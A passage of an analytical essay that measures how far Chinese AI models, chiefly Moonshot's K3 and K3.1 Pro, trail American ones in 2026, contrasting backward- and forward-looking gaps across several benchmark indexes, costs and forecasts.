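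Testers and investors seem to have learned something from these episodes. The US government took eight months after R1 to publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek, but it had results for K3 in a week. On the day K3 caused a sell-off, Google's shares fell 4.4 percent and Nvidia's a little over 2 percent, compared with 17 percent for Nvidia after R1. Specialists could also compare K3 with a long record of earlier models. A preliminary score put it exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, according to thezvi, so it was less surprising than the headlines suggested.

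Many headlines were less accurate. On 27 July, four days after the cyber test, the Washington Examiner published an opinion article titled *China blows past America on AI* (2026). The headline puts China ahead, but the opening paragraph describes it as "closing the gap quickly", which means it is still behind.

### Two kinds of gap

People who say that China is six months behind may mean that the leading models reached the current Chinese level six months ago, which is a backward-looking gap. Or they may mean that Chinese developers will need six months to reach today's leading level, which is a forward-looking gap.

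The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's present level four months ago, but the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level. Analysts can calculate the four months from existing scores, but the six months is a forecast because it assumes the follower will keep gaining 12 points a year.

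The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both kinds of gap for K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using two indexes for the backward-looking one. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines scores on nine sets of tasks using weights the company chooses. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory to place models on one scale.

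On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 estimated the backward-looking gap at about 1.5 months. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) earlier, and the estimate falls between those two intervals. It therefore depends on two Anthropic models released 12 days apart. When scaling01 compared trend lines for the two countries on the same index, the gap was 2.9 months, nearly twice as long.

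On the ECI, K3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That range does not include the uncertainty in K3's own score. The score of 155.5 was a preliminary calculation that combined early results from Epoch AI with Moonshot's own, and scaling01 gives a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. In scores published by Epoch AI, American models first reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the gap could have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

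Sebastian Raschka's estimates come from a third index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public, and by that measure K3 was 95 days behind. K3's weights came out on 27 July, and 95 days earlier was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Customers could already use K3 on 16 July, and counting from that date would make the gap 84 days.

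| Backward-looking gap | Source and date | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 months | scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | K3 with American models |
| 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary score | K3 with American models |
| 95 days | Raschka, for July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | K3 with closed models |
| 64 days | Raschka, for 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | K3.1 Pro with closed models |
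| 93 days | Raschka, for 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | K3.1 Pro with closed models |
| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models |
| 4 months on average | Epoch AI, from January 2026 | ECI | Best open-weight models with best closed models |
| 7 months on average | Epoch AI, from 2023 | ECI | Best Chinese models with best American models |

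Moonshot cut its gap by about a third between July and December, from 95 days when K3's weights came out to 64 days when K3.1 Pro's did. K3.1 Pro's 93-day figure was measured 29 days after its weights came out, so comparing it directly with K3's 95 days could suggest that almost nothing had changed. A backward-looking gap grows by a day for every day without a new release, then suddenly shrinks when one comes out. Outsiders who check only when a Chinese model is released will therefore always see the gap at its smallest.

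Percentages are a worse way to express the gap than months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. K3's preliminary ECI score was also about 3 percent below Fable 5's 160, yet that score puts K3 about five months behind. Like many indexes, the ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage difference between scores means little.

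The size of the forward-looking gap also depends on which dates are used. scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that launched in April through a restricted programme. Moonshot's trend pointed to late December 2026, and the overall Chinese trend to March 2027. scaling01 counts from Mythos's launch and so reports gaps of 8.6 and 11 months. Counted from mid-July, the same forecasts give gaps of about five to eight months.

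### Why the indexes disagree

The choice of tests can change the result a great deal. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 12 of the benchmarks tested vision and another 12 tested agents, leaving 11 for everything else. According to scaling01, none tested hacking, biology or very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI itself tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

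The Artificial Analysis index also favours K3's strengths, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of its weight. That weighting makes sense for a company choosing a model for such work, but it makes the index a poor measure of general ability.

Some experts suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular tests. Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3's uneven abilities suggested this. A test by Artificial Analysis is evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion. It used a private set of office tasks that Moonshot could not have trained on, and K3 scored 1543 to Fable 5's 1574. If these points work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of direct comparisons with K3.

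However, K3 took nearly an hour per task on that test and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Most of the indexes don't account for how much output a model needs to get its score. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort for all its published results, according to the model card. Dean Ball of OpenAI called K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens than Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, but this doesn't contradict Ball, because K3 could use fewer tokens than K2.6 and still use a lot.

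K3's cost advantage therefore depends on which model it is compared with. On the Intelligence Index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only 10 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. The 40 percent saving that Axios mentioned was relative to Opus 4.8, which was no longer the best American model.

Unreleased American models far above K3's level lengthen the forward-looking gap, because Chinese labs have further to go. They don't change the backward-looking gap, which depends on when American labs first reached K3's level. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 thought other strong models had probably finished training. Sacks was therefore right that the labs' private models put America further ahead, but nobody outside the labs could say by how much. Chinese labs also use their models internally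 before release, though outsiders know even less about those models.

### Which estimate to use

A business choosing a model for coding or office work will get the most use from the Artificial Analysis figures of roughly 1.5 to 3 months and the cost of the tasks it needs done. The ECI estimate of about five months is better for judging a lab's general ability because it covers more kinds of task and accounts for their difficulty. It is also less certain, since it came out within days of the release.

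UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is the best guide to how quickly hacking skills spread to models that anyone can download. It covers only models older than K3, and the gap differs between short and long tasks. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like a model 4.3 months older, according to Clark. On the simulated network, a longer task that is more like a real attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months for open models in general, using other organisations' data.

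Epoch AI's seven-month average is useful for judging whether a new figure is unusual, but it is a poor guide to any particular month and mostly reflects models that are now old. Epoch AI's four-month average for 2026 compares open models with closed ones, so it isn't strictly a gap between countries. The two gaps would differ if an American company released the best open model, or if a Chinese lab kept its best model closed.

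Officials who want to know how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model as strong as today's best need a forward-looking estimate. In one case that outsiders can check, K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 launched, and it scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Since scaling01 put Mythos Preview only slightly above Fable 5, the forecast that Moonshot would need until late December to match Mythos Preview may have set the date a little too late. But that forecast used the ECI, on which K3 had looked weaker, so it could still turn out to be right.

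### The July claims in December

The claim that China had erased America's lead was wrong in July and is still wrong. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 was clearly ahead of K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. American labs had kept making progress, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks after K3.

Fedasiuk's estimate of "something approaching a matter of weeks" was too low for K3 on most measures. It fits K3.1 Pro better, with a gap of 64 days, or about nine weeks, but only on an index from a company whose tests have given Moonshot relatively good results. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile", a more careful description than either side gave in July.

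SemiAnalysis had changed its view by August. Its *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long in each era as in the one before to match the first leading closed model. Three eras give only two comparisons, and the analysts chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Matching the model that began an era is also easier than matching the best one available now, so the catch-up time can halve while the leader stays ahead. The analysts describe a gap that closes and reopens as American labs find new methods, which fits the evidence better than their July view did.

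Views in Washington have changed too. Lutnick called DeepSeek "far behind" in 2025, but in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as having "near-frontier performance". The committee also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities taken from American models.
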